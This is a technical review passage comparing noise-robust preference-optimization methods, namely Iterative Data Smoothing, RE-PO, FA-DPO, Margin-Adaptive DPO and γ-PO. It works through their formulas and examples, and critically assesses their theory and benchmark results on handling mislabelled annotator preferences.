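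Suppose annotators compared responses A and B 100 times and preferred A 73 times, but compared C and D only once and preferred C. Both gaps start at zero, and b is 0.7. In each pass, every comparison moves its gap by 0.04 times the difference between its label and the model's prediction.

| Pass | Gap, A over B | Average label for A | Gap, C over D | Label for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0.730 | 0 | 1 |
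| 1 | 0.920 | 0.720 | 0.020 | 0.653 |
| 2 | 0.938 | 0.719 | 0.026 | 0.551 |
| 3 | 0.939 | 0.719 | 0.028 | 0.520 |

A gap of 0.995 would correspond to 73%, so the model has learned most of the frequent comparison after three passes. The 27 labels that originally favoured B now favour A with a probability of 0.70. For C and D, the label weakens before the model has learned much from it. The gap levels off just below 0.03, whereas the plain loss would have kept widening it.

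In a real dataset almost every pair appears only once, so a "rare" comparison means one that few other pairs resemble. C's label fades whether it is right or wrong. If the label marks a subtle distinction that few other pairs show, the model will mostly fail to learn that distinction.

### What the theory covers

Zhu and colleagues prove a result for a single pair of responses that annotators compared n times, choosing A in a share f of the comparisons. Write a for the model's learning rate, T for the training time, and s for a small upper limit on b · T. The model's probability for A then differs from f by at most the larger of

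2(1 − e^(−s)) and e^(−f(1 − f) · a · n · T).

With f = 0.73, s = 0.01 and a · n · T = 20, both terms are about 0.02, so the model is within two percentage points of the observed share. This result assumes that each response has its own freely adjustable score, the gap starts at zero, and the model learns much faster than the labels change. Inferring the true preference from the observed share also requires many independent labels.

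The same theorem guarantees that the labels have barely changed by time T (in this example, t is still at least 0.99), so it covers only the period in which the model is still learning from nearly the original labels. With a label step of 0.7 per pass, training is past that period after the first pass. For rare pairs, the paper gives only an informal argument that the label reaches one half before the gap has moved much.

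The paper also states that the method has only one resting point, at which all responses have equal scores. Training for long enough would then erase everything the model had learned. This follows from the equations in the proof, which treat labels for B's wins as mirror images of labels for A's wins. The printed update rule does not preserve that symmetry. In the example, the two kinds of label are 0.80 and 0.50 in A's favour after the first pass, while the mirror image of 0.80 would be 0.20. Under the printed rule, the labels and scores stop changing once every label equals the model's prediction, whatever the scores are. The rule therefore need not erase what the model has learned, but it can make any ranking permanent, including a wrong one.

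An appendix describes a variant that keeps the original labels and multiplies each pair's loss by 2t − 1, or by zero once t falls below one half. The correct scores are a resting point of this variant, but in preliminary experiments it still overfitted and did worse than the main method. This is a good reason not to infer much about a method's performance from its resting points.

### Tests with a known true score

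Zhu and colleagues first simulated 60 comparisons among 10 or 20 responses, with one random seed. Plain training overfitted, while the loss under Iterative Data Smoothing fell until it levelled off.

The language-model experiments kept the comparisons in HH-RLHF but replaced the human labels with ones drawn at random from Bradley–Terry probabilities. A reward model with 6 billion parameters, itself trained on HH-RLHF, supplied the true scores used to compute these probabilities. Reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters then learned from the new labels. Those trained the plain way began to overfit after one or two passes over the data, while those trained with smoothing continued to improve.

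They also tuned a small language model against each reward model. The true score started falling within a few thousand steps with the plain reward model but kept rising with the smoothed one. The results for summaries of Reddit posts were similar, even though the two methods' reward models differed little in accuracy there.

The experimenters know the true score of every response, so this design avoids the reliance on GPT-4 that weakened the Fudan evidence. But it also makes every label error an independent random draw, the kind of error that smoothing handles best. An annotator who consistently prefers longer answers would produce a frequent pattern, and the method learns frequent patterns. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they studied the variance in human preferences and that bias may contribute to the same problems.

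### The probability that a label is correct

Iterative Data Smoothing treats all annotators alike. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025; revised version presented at ICLR 2026) estimates how reliable each annotator is and combines this with the model's ranking to get a probability that each label is correct.

Let p = σ(Δ) be the model's probability that the chosen response really is better. Let q be the annotator's reliability, meaning the share of their labels that are correct. There are two ways for the annotator to produce the label. Either the chosen response is better and the annotator reports this correctly, which has probability p · q, or the rejected response is better and the annotator gets it wrong, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − q). By Bayes' rule, the probability that the label is correct is the first of these divided by their sum:

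t = p · q / [p · q + (1 − p)(1 − q)].

For example, take 100 pairs where the model gives response A a 20% chance of being better than B, and the annotator is right 90% of the time. If the model's probabilities are accurate, A is better in 20 pairs, and the annotator picks it in 18 of them. B is better in the other 80, and the annotator picks A in 8 of them. So when the annotator picks A, the label is correct in 18 of 26 cases, or 69%, even though the model favours B. If the annotator were right only 60% of the time, 27% of the labels favouring A would be correct.

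Since p is the logistic function of the gap, the formula simplifies to

t = σ(Δ + log(q / (1 − q))).

An annotator's reliability thus adds a constant to the reward gap. For q = 0.9, the constant is 2.20, so the label counts as probably wrong only if the gap is below −2.20.

RE-PO then trains the model with t as the soft label, so the push on the gap is t − σ(Δ). In the DPO version, this push is always upwards as long as q is above one half, because the constant is then positive and t is larger than σ(Δ). In that case RE-PO weakens doubtful labels a great deal but doesn't flip them, although Cao and colleagues write that it reverses the direction of training for a noisy label. At a gap of −2, the push is 0.430, compared with 0.881 under the plain loss.

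After each update, the method re-estimates q as the average of t over the annotator's labels. The practical version starts every annotator's q at 0.9 and moves it a tenth of the way towards the average in each batch. Cao and colleagues report that RE-PO lengthened training by about 11% on average, far less than training ten extra reward models would.

They also prove that repeating the update brings q to the annotator's true reliability from any starting value strictly between 0 and 1. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model whose preference probabilities are already exactly right and not all equal to one half. It doesn't show whether a model can become accurate while learning from annotators of unknown reliability, which is the harder problem.

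### RE-PO's results

Cao and colleagues tested the method on instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, using prompts from UltraFeedback and responses sampled from the models. These datasets don't identify annotators, so the experiments treat all labels as coming from one annotator with a single q.

RE-PO can also be added to losses other than DPO, and the experiments included three of them. IPO uses a squared loss to aim for a fixed gap, SimPO replaces the reference model with log-probabilities averaged over response length, and CPO drops the reference model and also raises the probability of the chosen response directly. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark where a language model compares each response with a reference answer. The win rates include the benchmark's correction for response length.

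| Loss | Mistral, standard | Mistral, fixed soft label | Mistral, RE-PO | Llama, standard | Llama, fixed soft label | Llama, RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5 | 29.7 | 35.5 | 40.8 | 41.3 | 44.1 |
| IPO | 30.8 | 29.7 | 32.9 | 43.6 | 40.3 | 48.3 |
| SimPO | 28.3 | 26.5 | 30.4 | 44.5 | 48.1 | 46.9 |
| CPO | 26.3 | 28.5 | 27.6 | 35.9 | 35.3 | 40.1 |

RE-PO beats the standard loss in all eight comparisons, by 3.4 points on average, and beats a fixed soft label in six of them. This is decent evidence that a separate estimate for each pair helps.

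The largest gain, 7.0 points for DPO on Mistral, is probably overstated, because the main experiments use the settings that scored best on this same model and benchmark. Cao and colleagues varied the starting value of q and the speed of its updates, and used the combination with the best length-corrected score. The other settings scored 30.1 to 33.4, which is 1.6 to 4.9 points above standard DPO. With the two slowest update speeds, the win rates without length correction were 27.8 and 27.2, slightly below standard DPO's 28.6.

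The MultiPref dataset identifies its 227 human annotators, so RE-PO can estimate a separate reliability q for each one. RE-PO raised the length-corrected win rate of DPO from 28.8 to 31.8 on Mistral and from 36.7 to 41.1 on Llama. The gains were similar with a second judge model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. RE-PO was not run on MultiPref with one shared q, so it isn't clear how much the separate reliabilities contributed. The gains were about as large on UltraFeedback with a single q. Most annotators had an estimated reliability near 1, and a smaller group had much lower values. A low value can also mean that a careful annotator applies a different standard from the majority, as in many of the disagreements that Yeh and colleagues examined.

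Cao and colleagues also checked the reliability estimates directly. They took GPT-4o's labels as the truth, added random errors to copies of UltraFeedback, and trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model. The estimated q closely followed the true value as the errors increased, with either one or two simulated annotators. This is encouraging, but q is an average over thousands of labels, so it can be accurate even if the method misjudges many individual pairs.

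The paper gives two examples of individual pairs. In one, the prompt asks for a single category number. The chosen response gives the right number but then adds a long series of invented questions and answers, while the rejected response gives the number and a one-line explanation. RE-PO estimated a probability of 0.037 that this label is correct. In the other, the chosen response also continues far past the answer, and the estimated probability is 0.011. Both estimates look right, but these are obvious cases, and two hand-picked examples can't show how often RE-PO assigns a low probability to a correct label.

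### Letting the error rate depend on the pair

RE-PO assumes that an annotator is equally likely to make a mistake on every pair. This is unrealistic, since two long and similar essays are harder to compare than a correct sum and an incorrect one. FA-DPO, the method from *When Human Preferences Flip* (AAAI proceedings, March 2026), instead uses a separate swap probability ε for each pair.

A logistic regression computes ε from six numbers: the average and the absolute difference of the two responses' lengths, log-probabilities, and implicit rewards. Because the differences are absolute, swapping the responses leaves ε unchanged. ε can therefore mark a pair as error-prone but can't indicate which response is better.

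The loss is the negative log-probability of the observed label:

loss = −log[(1 − ε) · p + ε · (1 − p)].

If ε = 1 − q, the expression in brackets equals the denominator in RE-PO's formula, and the two methods push on the gap with the same strength. In practice, FA-DPO can reverse the labels of individual pairs because their ε can exceed one half, whereas RE-PO reverses labels only if it estimates that an annotator is wrong more often than right.

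*When Human Preferences Flip* proves that this loss is consistent, meaning that with unlimited data, minimising it on the corrupted labels gives the same model as minimising the ordinary loss on clean labels. This requires that the true ε of every pair is known and that none equals one half. A second theorem shows that the logistic regression converges quickly to the true ε if the model's preference probabilities are already correct and stay away from one half, and if the six features vary enough to separate their effects. Each theorem therefore assumes what the other is meant to establish. Neither covers the actual procedure, in which the model and the regression both start out wrong and are each trained using the other's estimates.

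The experimenters swapped some of the labels in UltraFeedback. They scored each pair from its features with a randomly initialised logistic model, adjusted to produce the intended share of swaps, and swapped the label wherever the score exceeded 0.8. FA-DPO could use only the length features to detect the swaps. The table gives the percentage of clean test pairs that a 1-billion-parameter model ranked correctly.

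| Labels swapped | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2 | 61.8 | 58.6 | 55.4 | 51.9 |
| Chowdhury and colleagues' single-rate correction | 70.1 | 65.9 | 61.7 | 56.9 | 47.7 |
| FA-DPO | 73.1 | 67.2 | 69.8 | 71.0 | 70.8 |

The 0% column is not directly comparable with the others because its runs used a larger, unfiltered training set and all six features. In the other columns, FA-DPO does better with 40% of the labels swapped than with 10%. This makes sense because the experimenters swapped the label of every pair above the cut-off and no others, so a model that learns this rule can undo nearly all the damage. FA-DPO also outperformed DPO on larger models. With 40% of the labels swapped, Llama-3.1-8B reached 78.9% with FA-DPO and 65.0% with DPO.

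Annotators' real errors are unlikely to follow such a simple rule. The runs without added swaps are closer to normal use, and they show a mixed benefit. FA-DPO ranked more test pairs correctly than DPO, but its responses beat the starting model's slightly less often (66.85% of the time, against 67.00% for DPO).

The method also cannot reliably distinguish annotator errors from the model's own limits. If the model and the labels disagree mostly on long responses, the annotators may have been tired, or a model with 1 billion parameters may be unable to judge long responses. Either way, the regression learns that labels on long responses are doubtful.

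### When the model is wrong and the label is right

Suppose a label is correct, but the model has learned a wrong pattern from other pairs that keeps this pair's gap at −4. The table shows how strongly the label still pushes the gap in the right direction under each method.

| Method | Push on the gap |
|---|---|
| Plain loss | 0.982 up |
| RE-PO, q = 0.9 | 0.124 up |
| Iterative Data Smoothing, b = 0.7, after three passes | 0.027 up |
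| FA-DPO, ε = 0.8 | 0.013 down |

If the label were wrong, the developer would want these small pushes. All three methods use the model being trained to judge whether a label is wrong, rather than learning the weights from a separate objective, so each needs some other protection against the model's early mistakes.

Zhu and colleagues noticed that bad labels in one pass could damage the reward model, so at the end of each pass they returned to the checkpoint with the lowest loss on a validation set. Since the method never revises the validation labels, a harmful revision can raise the validation loss. This is the most convincing of the three safeguards, and it worked in an experiment where the label errors were random. With human labels, the validation set would usually come from the same annotators as the training set, so the check would not detect a habit they all share.

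Cao and colleagues acknowledge that with a badly misaligned model, RE-PO could put high confidence in incorrect labels and fail to remove the noise. They respond that they start from instruction-tuned models that already have sensible preferences, and that they never observed this failure. But in the DPO version, every gap starts at zero however good the model is, so t is 0.9 for every label at the first step. The model's initial quality can affect what it learns next, but not these first values of t. SimPO and CPO compute their gaps without a reference model, so the argument about starting from a good model fits them better.

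FA-DPO begins with a warm-up that trains the model with ordinary DPO on the uncorrected labels. The reasoning is that neural networks learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors, so an early model's estimates of which labels are wrong should be fairly reliable. With 20% of the labels swapped in HH_Golden, a dataset whose chosen and rejected responses are easy to tell apart, the warm-up raised accuracy from 77–85% to 97–99%. The warm-up works only if the general pattern in the labels is correct, because the model also learns a widespread bias early.

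One cannot tell from the observed labels alone whether training has gone badly wrong in this way. Replacing p with 1 − p and ε with 1 − ε leaves FA-DPO's loss unchanged, so a model that reverses every preference and treats most labels as wrong fits the data exactly as well as the correct model. The same is true of RE-PO with q in place of ε. Both methods avoid the reversed solution by assuming, in effect, that most labels are right. RE-PO starts q at 0.9, and FA-DPO warms up on the labels as given.

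## Weights and margins from one separately trained reward model (Margin-Adaptive DPO)

RE-PO and FA-DPO assess each label using the model that is still being trained on it. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (Rho, 2025) instead trains a reward model on the preference pairs first, freezes it, and uses its reward gaps to weight the pairs in DPO, so the weights stay fixed while the language model trains. The method (MADPO) needs one extra training run, compared with ten for the ensemble of Wang and colleagues. However, it relies entirely on a single reward model that was trained on the same labels it is used to assess.

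### From a frozen reward gap to a weight

Write g for the frozen reward model's gap on a pair, and Δ for the implicit reward gap of the language model in training. The loss is

loss = −w(g) · log σ(Δ).

Rho builds the weight from a multiplier c, which depends on the size of g:

c = c_min + (c_max − c_min) / [1 + k · e^(λ(|g| − τ))], with k = (c_max − 1) / (1 − c_min).

The threshold τ separates small gaps from large ones. The multiplier is close to c_max when g is near zero, equals 1 when |g| = τ, and falls towards c_min for larger gaps. λ sets how sharp the transition is. The weight is then

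w = σ(c · g) / σ(g) if g > −τ, and w = 1 if g ≤ −τ.

Rho chose this ratio so that the weighted labels look as if they came from judges with a gap of c · g instead of g. For example, if the reward model scores one response 0.5 above the other in each of 100 similar pairs, and its probabilities are accurate, about 62 labels favour the higher-scored response (g = 0.5) and 38 favour the other one (g = −0.5). With c_max = 4, c_min = 0.25, τ = 7 and λ = 1, one of the settings Rho tested, the two groups get weights of 1.41 and 0.32. The weighted labels count as 88 against 12, and a language model that fits them reaches a gap of 1.99, about four times the original.

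The table gives the same calculation for a small, a medium and a large gap.

| Size of gap | Multiplier c | Weight if the label agrees with the reward model | Weight if it disagrees | Gap that fits the weighted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.98 | 1.41 | 0.32 | 1.99 |
| 3 | 3.74 | 1.05 | 0.0003 | 11.2 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 1 | 9.95 |

MADPO strengthens the preference in small-gap pairs, but mostly by discounting labels that contradict the reward model's ranking. In this setting, a label that matches the ranking gets at most about 1.42 times its normal weight. A label with a gap of −3 keeps 0.03% of its weight, which effectively drops the pair.

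The method barely affects pairs with large gaps. Rho writes that a c_min near 0 makes the model almost entirely ignore obvious preferences, but σ(c · g) is at least 0.5 for any positive g, so the weight cannot fall below 0.5. With the settings above, it never falls below 0.949 for these pairs. Oddly, pairs with a gap of 3 get a higher target than pairs with a gap of 10.

The treatment of strongly negative gaps is harder to defend. A pair with a gap of −6 keeps 1% of its weight, while a pair at −7 or below keeps its full weight. The reward model's scores contradict these labels most strongly, and in the Fudan group's check with GPT-4, labels were most often wrong at the lowest gaps. Rho acknowledges that such pairs may be mislabelled. The cut-off is there for numerical reasons, because without it the formula would give a pair at −10 a weight of about 1,080. Setting the weight to zero there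 would also have prevented this, and would have been more consistent with the treatment of the pairs just above the cut-off.

### What the theory covers

Rho proves that the language model's best gap is c · g for gaps smaller than τ, assuming an ideal reward model and labels that follow its Bradley–Terry probabilities. For larger gaps, the proof shows that a smaller c gives a smaller target but not by how much, and the table suggests that the difference is very small.

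The proof also averages over both labels that a pair could have received, but most datasets have only one label per pair. A single pair with a gap of 0.5 has no target under MADPO, and training pushes its gap up 1.41 times as hard as usual. The target appears only if the language model treats many similar pairs alike.

The stability result is simpler. Each pair's weight w is a fixed number below 2 that multiplies the slope of its DPO loss, so the slope is always less than twice what it would be under plain DPO. This prevents exploding gradients, but it would hold equally for badly chosen weights under the same limit.

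A further theorem bounds the difference between the loss computed with the estimated reward model and the loss computed with the ideal one. One part of the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, but it is multiplied by 2 + e^(4a) + e^(−4a), where a is the largest possible absolute reward. For rewards between −3 and 3, the range in Rho's simulation, that factor is about 163,000. The other part does not shrink with more data, and it is negligible only if the rewards are almost linear in the model's parameters, which is generally untrue of neural networks. The theorem therefore gives little practical assurance, although the actual error could be far smaller than the bound.

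The theorem also doesn't count biases that the annotators share as error. It measures error against an ideal reward model, which Rho defines as the one that makes the observed labels most probable. If the annotators share a bias, more data therefore brings the estimate closer to a model that reproduces it.

### Results with a known reward and with human labels

In the October 2025 experiments, Rho trained the 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 to write positive film reviews. An existing sentiment classifier scored every response between −3 and 3, and this score served as the true reward. Rho then simulated each preference by adding random noise to the rewards of two responses and choosing the response with the higher total, which reproduces the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

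Each of the three datasets had 12,000 pairs, 10,000 for training and 2,000 for evaluation. In the "high quality" set, the language model generated both responses. In the "low quality" set, every pair combined a high-scoring generated response with a real negative review. The "medium" set was half of each. The table gives the mean true reward of the trained models' responses. β-DPO adjusts β for each batch using the language model's own gaps.

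| Method | High quality | Medium quality | Low quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.62 | 1.71 | 1.48 |
| IPO | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| β-DPO | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.76 |
| MADPO | 2.23 | 2.23 | 1.95 |

These differences are large, and the standard errors Rho reports are at most 0.05. The dataset names are misleading, because "low quality" means that the pairs are easy, and easy pairs have fewer wrong labels. The high-quality set, which pairs similar responses, has the most labels that contradict the true reward. MADPO's lead is also largest there, as expected, since it discounts labels that contradict the reward model. The wrong labels are all random, so a reward model can average them out.

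Another explanation is that MADPO simply trains more aggressively. Multiplying the target gap by four has the same effect as dividing β by four, and Rho describes the method in these terms. DPO and IPO ran only at β = 0.1, while Rho searched over six settings for MADPO and five for β-DPO. IPO did worst, and its target at this β is an implicit gap of only 0.5 on every pair. The task scores only positive sentiment, so moving further from the reference model does little harm to the score. A DPO run at β = 0.025 would have helped separate the two explanations.

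The June 2026 revision moved to a more realistic task, summarizing Reddit posts, using human preference labels and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. A language model judged each pair of summaries twice, swapping their order the second time, and a win counted only if both verdicts agreed. Rho reports that MADPO beat plain DPO and β-DPO across several sampling temperatures.

The revised paper also varied the method's settings and compared the results with the base model before preference training. With τ = 7, the net win rate rose from about 39.0% at c_max = 2 to 58.7% at c_max = 6. Rho concludes that amplifying small-gap pairs drives the improvement, and an ablation supports this. But raising c_max also further reduces the weight of pairs whose labels disagree with the reward model. If λ and c_min follow the same rule as in October, the weight of a pair with a gap of −0.5 falls from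 0.71 to 0.13 over this range, while the weight of a pair at +0.5 only rises from 1.17 to 1.53. Removing the pairs whose labels disagree with the reward model and then running plain DPO might achieve much of the same gain.

Finally, Rho inverted 30% of the labels and trained without the usual limit on gradient size. Training was severely unstable without the cut-off at −τ, but with it the gradients stayed close to those of plain DPO. This confirms that the cut-off stabilizes the gradients, but the test didn't measure whether MADPO learns the right preferences from such data. Rho acknowledges that the human-label results come from one model family and one task.

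### An earlier margin from the batch average

A simpler way to turn a reward model's scores into a margin dates from April 2024. Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, compute the average reward gap of each training batch, μ, and treat it as a measure of the model's confidence. A pair whose own gap Δ is below the average gets the margin, and every other pair keeps the plain loss:

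loss = −log σ(Δ − μ) if Δ < μ, and loss = −log σ(Δ) otherwise.

The reward model supplies the margin for its own training, so there is no separate estimator. All pairs below the average get the same margin, so it doesn't estimate how much better each chosen response is. If the average is 1, the upward push is 0.27 for a pair just above it and 0.50 for a pair just below it.

The margin increases the effect of a wrong label that the model has detected, although Qin and colleagues expect it to reduce the effect of noisy labels. For example, at a gap of −2 and an average of 1, the margin raises the push towards the label from 0.881 to 0.953. The Fudan group's margin instead reduces the effect of such labels.

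The method still improved accuracy in all 30 combinations of five models and six preference datasets. The table shows the gains in percentage points on held-out test pairs.

| Model | HH-RLHF | OASST1 | WebGPT | SHP | Chatbot Arena | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 410M | 6.31 | 2.48 | 1.02 | 1.25 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| TinyLlama, 1.1B | 0.54 | 1.09 | 1.04 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
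| Pythia, 1.4B | 0.89 | 1.72 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Pythia, 2.8B | 0.31 | 1.94 | 2.10 | 0.55 | 1.08 | 0.63 |
| Llama, 7B | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.15 |

The median gain is about 0.7 points. Many of the individual differences would be within the noise, but it is hard to explain by chance that all 30 are improvements. The 6.31-point gain is probably partly due to a weak baseline, since the smallest Pythia model scored 58.9% with plain training and the next larger one 67.6%. The average gain for the 7-billion-parameter model was only 0.4 points, and Qin and colleagues note that the benefit may level off as models get larger.

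They also tried margins from GPT-4, which graded part of HH-RLHF on a four-level scale of preference strength like the one Llama 2's annotators used. Training a reward model with these margins raised its accuracy on the HH-RLHF test set from 60.8% to 61.7%. That is similar to the typical gain from using the batch average, which contains no information about the strength of individual pairs. Some of the benefit of margins may therefore come from widening reward gaps in general.

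To test downstream performance, Qin and colleagues had language models write up to 256 responses to each of 500 prompts and used a reward model to choose the best. The chosen responses won more than half of their comparisons. Win rates were highest with 64 candidates for the 410-million-parameter reward model and 8 for the 2.8-billion-parameter one. The paper describes the responses they were compared against only as baselines. If a reward model trained without the margin chose those baselines, the win rates support the margin, but if they were unselected, almost any useful reward model would choose responses that beat them.

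### Can the same labels also supply the strength?

MADPO treats the frozen reward model as, in Rho's words, a "ground-truth source of preference margins". This premise has a problem even if every annotator is unbiased. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) point out in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* that binary choices determine only the reward difference divided by the noise in the judgement. A difference of 0.5 with a noise scale of 1 and a difference of 2 with a noise scale of 4 both give a 62% preference. The first could be a slight improvement that people judge consistently, and the second a large one on a vague prompt. A reward model gives both a gap of 0.5, so MADPO amplifies them equally.

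Reward models also assign sizeable reward gaps to pairs where people see no difference. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained a reward model on the majority labels of MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and tested it on held-out pairs. The model gave its preferred response an average probability of 79% on pairs where no annotator rejected the majority's choice, and 66% on pairs that most annotators called a tie. Skywork, a much larger reward model with 27 billion parameters, averaged 84% and 76% on the same two groups. With the MADPO settings above, a pair at 66% gets a target of about 93%, so the language model would learn a strong preference between two responses that most annotators considered equal.

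In these tests, the predicted gap between two responses was similar whether annotators agreed or disagreed. On a second dataset, HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict helpfulness ratings from 1 to 5. Its ratings for the two responses differed by 1.57 points on average when annotators agreed, and by 1.34 when some significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other. Pairs with small gaps are thus a mixed group, and amplifying them does not always help. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) found that leaving out pairs with small quality margins can improve results, particularly when the preferences come from noisy human ratings.

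In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) tested directly whether reward models learn how strong a preference is. They trained the same 1-billion-parameter reward model on 25 subsets of each of two datasets, with each pair missing from five of the 25 subsets. When a pair was in the training data, the strength the user stated was among the best predictors of how confidently the model ranked the pair correctly. Stated strength had much less influence on held-out pairs, and in the PRISM dataset it had almost none except at the extremes.

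MADPO scores the pairs its reward model trained on, but the weak held-out result is probably a better guide to how well that model estimates preference strength than the more encouraging in-sample result. A reward model trained on one binary label per pair has to infer strength from what it learned on other pairs, whereas the models tested in-sample had more direct information. The training objective for the PRISM models included the users' strength ratings. In the other dataset, Verhoeven and colleagues derived strength from several users' judgements of the same responses, so other training examples contained some of that information.

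Training the reward model for longer would not help. *Command A* (2025), the report on Cohere's language model, found that reward models memorised so much of their training data that performance collapsed on a second pass over it. A reward model that has memorised every label gives every pair a positive gap. With the settings above, all of MADPO's weights would then lie between 0.95 and 1.42, and the method would be close to plain DPO. MADPO therefore needs a reward model that has learned enough to recognise wrong labels but has not fitted them. Rho's October experiments used early stopping to limit memorisation.

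Both *Command A* and Khorasani and colleagues use information from people about preference strength. Cohere's second training stage used about 350,000 high-quality examples. It took soft labels from human strength ratings or model ensembles, and used fixed targets of 0.999 for trusted labels and 0.5 for trusted ties. When an ensemble contradicted the human label, the pair went into the first stage instead.

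Khorasani and colleagues take the margin m from annotators' strength ratings and use models only to estimate a noise scale q for each prompt:

loss = −log σ((Δ − m) / q).

Khorasani and colleagues fit q using five auxiliary models, scoring each prompt with the one that had not trained on it, and restrict q to between 0.5 and 2 so that no estimate can dominate. They also tested a version that divides each response's log-probability ratio by the response's length. Llama-3.1-8B trained this way beat a matched DPO model in 68.0% of comparisons on 400 prompts and 65.3% on 800, with another Skywork reward model as judge. On AlpacaEval, its length-corrected win rate was 21.6%, against 16.4% for DPO. This version combines human margins, the noise scale and the length correction, so the results don't show how much each contributes. Khorasani and colleagues also caution that q may reflect the auxiliary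 models' own errors as well as uncertainty among annotators, even though every score is a held-out estimate.

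## Margins from the reward gap of the model being trained

γ-PO sets each pair's margin from the current reward gap of the language model being trained, so it doesn't need a separate reward model, which Rho uses to compute its weights. Sun, Wu and colleagues introduced the method in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (June 2025). They illustrate it with a prompt about relieving work stress. One pair compares a weekend of hiking (reward 0.9) with stretching at work (0.8), and another compares talking to friends (0.8) with getting drunk (0.1). The second pair has a larger gap, so γ-PO treats its label as more trustworthy and gives it a larger margin.

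### Deriving the margin

The language model trains on the usual margin loss, −log σ(Δ − m), with a separate margin m for each pair. Write m₀ for a baseline margin that the developer chooses. Before each update, γ-PO chooses the margins for n pairs by minimising

average of −log σ(Δ − m), plus τ · Σ p · log(n · p), where p = m / (n · m₀).

Here p is the pair's share of the total margin, which is fixed at n · m₀. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between these shares and an equal split. It is zero when every pair has the margin m₀ and grows as the margins become more unequal, and τ sets how much that costs. (The main text of the paper prints the penalty with the wrong sign, which would reward unequal margins, but the gradient in the appendix has the right one.)

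The slope of this objective with respect to a pair's share is

m₀ · σ(m − Δ) + τ · [1 + log(m / m₀)].

At the minimum this slope must be the same for every pair, since otherwise shifting some margin from one pair to another would lower the total. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for m gives

m = A · e^(−(m₀/τ) · σ(m − Δ)),

where A is the same for all pairs and makes the margins average m₀. Because m appears on both sides, the training code finds it by repeated adjustment, in 20 rounds over 256 recent gaps. This adds less than 1% to the training time.

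The term σ(m − Δ) is also the upward push on the pair's gap, so the pair with the largest margin always has the smallest push. γ-PO therefore never pushes harder on a large-gap pair than on a small-gap pair in the same batch. Sun and colleagues' claim that it prioritises high-confidence pairs is true only in comparison with a fixed margin.

The table works this out for a batch of four pairs with m₀ = 1.

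| Gap | Margin, τ = 10 | Margin, τ = 1 | Margin, no penalty | Push, fixed margin of 1 | Push, γ-PO with τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.881 | 0.837 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.622 | 0.579 |
| 2 | 1.02 | 1.10 | 0 | 0.269 | 0.288 |
| 6 | 1.04 | 1.45 | 4 | 0.007 | 0.010 |

The penalty prevents the result in the fourth column, where the pair with the largest gap gets the entire margin. Sun and colleagues say it stops margins from falling towards minus infinity, which would otherwise be the easiest way to reduce the loss, but the fixed total in the procedure they actually use already rules this out.

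Margins in γ-PO also can't be negative, so the method offers almost no protection against wrong labels. When the model ranks a pair against its label, the pair's gradient weight is at least what it would be with no margin, which is 0.982 at a gap of −4. RE-PO reduces that weight to 0.124.

The paper also presents γ-PO as a form of label smoothing, with more smoothing for ambiguous pairs. But for the pair with a gap of 0.5 in the table, its formula implies a swapped-label probability of about −0.15, which is invalid. The formula also assumes that the change in the margin is much smaller than the gap, so it doesn't apply to the near-zero gaps that matter most here.

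### Benchmark results

γ-PO works with any loss that uses a gap. γ-DPO takes the implicit reward gap, so all its margins equal m₀ at the first step, when every gap is zero. γ-SimPO takes SimPO's length-averaged gap. SimPO already has a fixed margin, so γ-SimPO only makes it adaptive. DPO has none, so a comparison of γ-DPO with DPO mixes the effect of adding a margin with the effect of adapting it.

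For each prompt in UltraFeedback, Sun and colleagues generated five responses, scored them with an existing reward model, and paired the best with the worst. The table shows the average of three win rates, two from AlpacaEval 2 (with and without length correction) and one from Arena-Hard.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.7 | 19.9 | 64.6 | 39.5 |
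| DPO, soft label | 42.0 | 20.7 | 64.4 | 44.2 |
| β-DPO | 42.9 | 20.5 | 65.0 | 41.6 |
| γ-DPO | 42.0 | 21.0 | 67.6 | 45.7 |
| SimPO | 44.1 | 26.9 | 63.6 | 40.2 |
| SimPO, soft label | 45.0 | 27.1 | 64.9 | 44.0 |
| β-SimPO | 45.2 | 27.7 | 64.3 | 41.0 |
| γ-SimPO | 47.1 | 29.0 | 66.6 | 46.0 |

γ-PO has the best average in seven of the eight comparisons. The paper's headline gain of 4.4% is a relative figure, and it matches the average improvement of γ-SimPO over the best competing method on each of the 12 individual scores. Some of those improvements are small. On Llama and Gemma, the length-corrected win rate rose by only 1.1 points over SimPO, with a standard error of about 1.5.

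The paper calls its soft-label baseline rDPO, after the method of Chowdhury and colleagues, but the baseline's formula is an ordinary soft label without their bias correction. It still achieves about two thirds of γ-SimPO's gain on Qwen.

It's also unclear how much the margins adapted. Under the rule above, the largest margin in a batch can be at most e^(m₀/τ) times the smallest. The paper's settings give the following limits if its listed margins are fractions of β, a reading that fits its plots for every model except Mistral.

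| Model | m₀ | τ | Largest possible ratio of margins | Gain over SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3 | 3 | 2.72 | 5.8 |
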